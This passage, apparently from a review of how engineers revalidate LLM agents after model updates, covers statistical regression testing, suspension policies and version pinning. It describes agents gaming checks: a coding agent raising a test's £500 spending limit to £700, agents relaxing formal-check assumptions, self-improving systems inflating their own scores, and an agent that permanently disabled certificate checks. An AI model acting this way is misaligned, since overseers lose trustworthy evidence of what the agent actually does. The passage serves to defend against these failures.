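His test runs were also unusually cheap. He estimates that one run of a complex agent costs $5 to $15. At that price, even 22 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $5,500 to $16,500. Testing 50 scenarios also creates a statistical problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

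1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

AgentAssay therefore applies a stricter standard when there are many scenarios. With 50 scenarios, even the result with the smallest p-value counts as a regression only if that value is at most 0.05/50, or 0.001.

An agent may pass many tests that leave much of it unexamined. If it has ten tools and the tests use only three, a fault in the other seven could go unnoticed, like the landing plan that never ran in the low-fuel example. AgentAssay reports the share of tools that the tests have used. It can also damage the agent on purpose, for example by altering its prompt, to check whether any tests then fail.

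Developers often use another language model to judge the agent's answers. Bhardwaj warns that this adds a second source of random variation, and recommends fixed rules for judging where possible. Updating the judging model can also change the pass rate of an unchanged agent. Engineers can separate this effect from the effect of changes to the agent by using the new judge to regrade the old agent's answers.

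### When a new model ends an approval

Some researchers propose that an agent should lose its approval when its model changes. The strictest version comes from Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, who write about agents in financial institutions. When a provider releases a new version of the model, the institution would:

1. suspend every agent that uses the model
2. discard the record of normal reasoning against which it monitors each agent
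3. repeat the validation tests and build a new record, from at least 500 runs for an agent in the highest of three risk tiers
4. return the agent to service only if it passes

Agents in the two highest tiers would have no exemptions. Changing the prompt would also require new validation, and the institution would automatically compare the prompt in use with the approved one to detect unauthorised edits.

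Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 connected agents using artificial data. They made one agent fail, and their system blocked the six others that depended on it, directly or indirectly. They did not simulate a new model version, so only argument supports suspending agents in that case.

Vyas and colleagues suggest a less drastic routine for process plants. The operator fixes the application to one named version of the model and records that version with every decision. Before an update, the operator replays a set of recorded faults and accepts the new model only if the validator approves its proposals, since similar wording is not enough. Vyas and colleagues expect updates to break the format of the model's output more often than its reasoning, and a broken format is easy to detect automatically. Their paper is a tutorial and contains no measurements of how well the routine works.

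Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose five levels of independence for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it without supervision. An agent would automatically drop a level if a model update made its measured results worse. One of their measures is how often an agent edits code and hands it back without any check after the last edit. From 45 sessions by one developer, they estimate that this happened in 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

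That estimate is a starting point for comparing models, but Khan and K S have not yet tested the automatic demotion. Their prototype also records only that a check took place, so a failed check counts the same as a successful one, and a new model could improve its score by running more checks and ignoring the results.

Suspension gives the best protection against an unknown change, but it can leave an operator with no working agent. Fixing the version lets the old agent keep working while engineers test the new one. This works only while the provider keeps the old version available, and Vyas and colleagues warn that models on a provider's servers may change without notice even when they have version numbers. An operator therefore also needs a few regular tests with known results to detect unannounced changes.

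An update may also arrive while an agent is partway through a long task. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic ran the old and new versions of its research agent side by side and moved users across gradually, so that agents could finish the work they had started. Engineers who do the same should check that the two versions can share files and messages safely.

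### Agents that edit their own tests

A coding agent that can edit any file in a project can usually edit the tests too. Suppose a company's travel agent must not spend more than £500 without approval, and a test enforces this limit. A coding agent revises the travel agent, which then buys a ticket for £600 and fails the test. The coding agent raises the limit in the test to £700, and every test passes.

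A failed check of A ∥ E ⊨ P can pass if someone changes the agent A, the environment model E or the property P. Only a change to A repairs the agent. The new limit of £700 changes P, so the company now has evidence that the travel agent obeys a different rule.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) discusses the same problem in agents that design computer chips. An agent can "solve" a design that is too slow by relaxing the required speed, or get a failed formal check to pass by adding assumptions about the chip's surroundings that rule out the failing case. In the low-fuel example, the environment model without fuel warnings also ruled out the failing case.

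The agent may still be right that a test is wrong, for example if fares have risen and the company should allow £700. Wang accepts such corrections but treats them as changes to the specification, which need a separate review. In his proposal, the agent can read the test results but cannot edit the requirements, assumptions or official tests. Any change to these creates a new version of the criteria, which someone with authority over them must approve. Engineers should then run the old agent against the new test as well, because results from different tests are not comparable.

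Asking a second agent to approve the change may not help much. Wang points out that the second agent may have learned from the same training data as the first or misread the specification in the same way. He illustrates his proposal with an artificial example and has not measured how well it works in practice.

An agent can also weaken a check without changing a test. TraceFix made five of its 29 corrections because the model checker had run out of time. Some of these simplified how the agents retry failed work in the formal model, but the running agents kept the original behaviour, so the proof applied to a simpler protocol than the one in use. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this narrows the guarantee, and found that verification helped less consistently on these tasks.

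The risk is greater for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, cite research in which a system's own acceptance scores rose while its externally measured correctness fell. They warn that if a system can revise its criteria, a higher score may mean only that the criteria have changed. Developers then have to reassess the evaluations and safeguards for all later updates.

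### How well test environments represent real use

A revised agent can pass fair, unaltered tests and still fail in service because its working conditions differ from the test conditions. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, agents with the monitor completed an average of 94.8% of their objectives when all the tools worked, but only 84.5% when the researchers introduced two faults per run. Tests without faults would not have revealed this drop.

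Unrealistic tests can also teach an agent bad habits. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that revises its own instructions. Some test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning because no outside authority has vouched for the site. The agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean set of tests.

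Real work may also last much longer than a test. In Khan and K S's records, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than a day, while Bhardwaj's experiments did not include agents that take hundreds of steps. An agent that handles a short task well might lose track of its instructions during a longer one, and a short test would not reveal this.

Researchers can misjudge real use even when they have records of it. Khan and K S counted how often agents checked their work. They first looked mainly for standard software tests and found no check in 42.1% of episodes. They then discovered that agents more often checked their work in other ways, such as running the edited program or opening a web page. Including these checks lowered the figure to 25.1%, and correcting for classification errors lowered it to 23.4%.

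Engineers can make tests more realistic by basing them on recorded work, as Vyas and colleagues do with faults in a plant. But a recording shows only how the surroundings responded to the old agent. If the new agent asks a customer a different question, the recording won't contain the customer's answer. The engineers need a simulated customer or plant that can respond to the new action, and they have to check that simulation against reality, as they would with an aircraft simulation.

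Even then, it is hard to predict from test results how often an agent will fail in service. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining these agents and found many controlled evaluations but much less evidence from real engineering work or long periods of operation. Operators can gather some of that evidence by introducing the new version gradually, as they can with aircraft, and comparing its failures in service with those in the tests. If customers report a kind of failure that the tests never produced, engineers should add it to the test environment before evaluating the next update.
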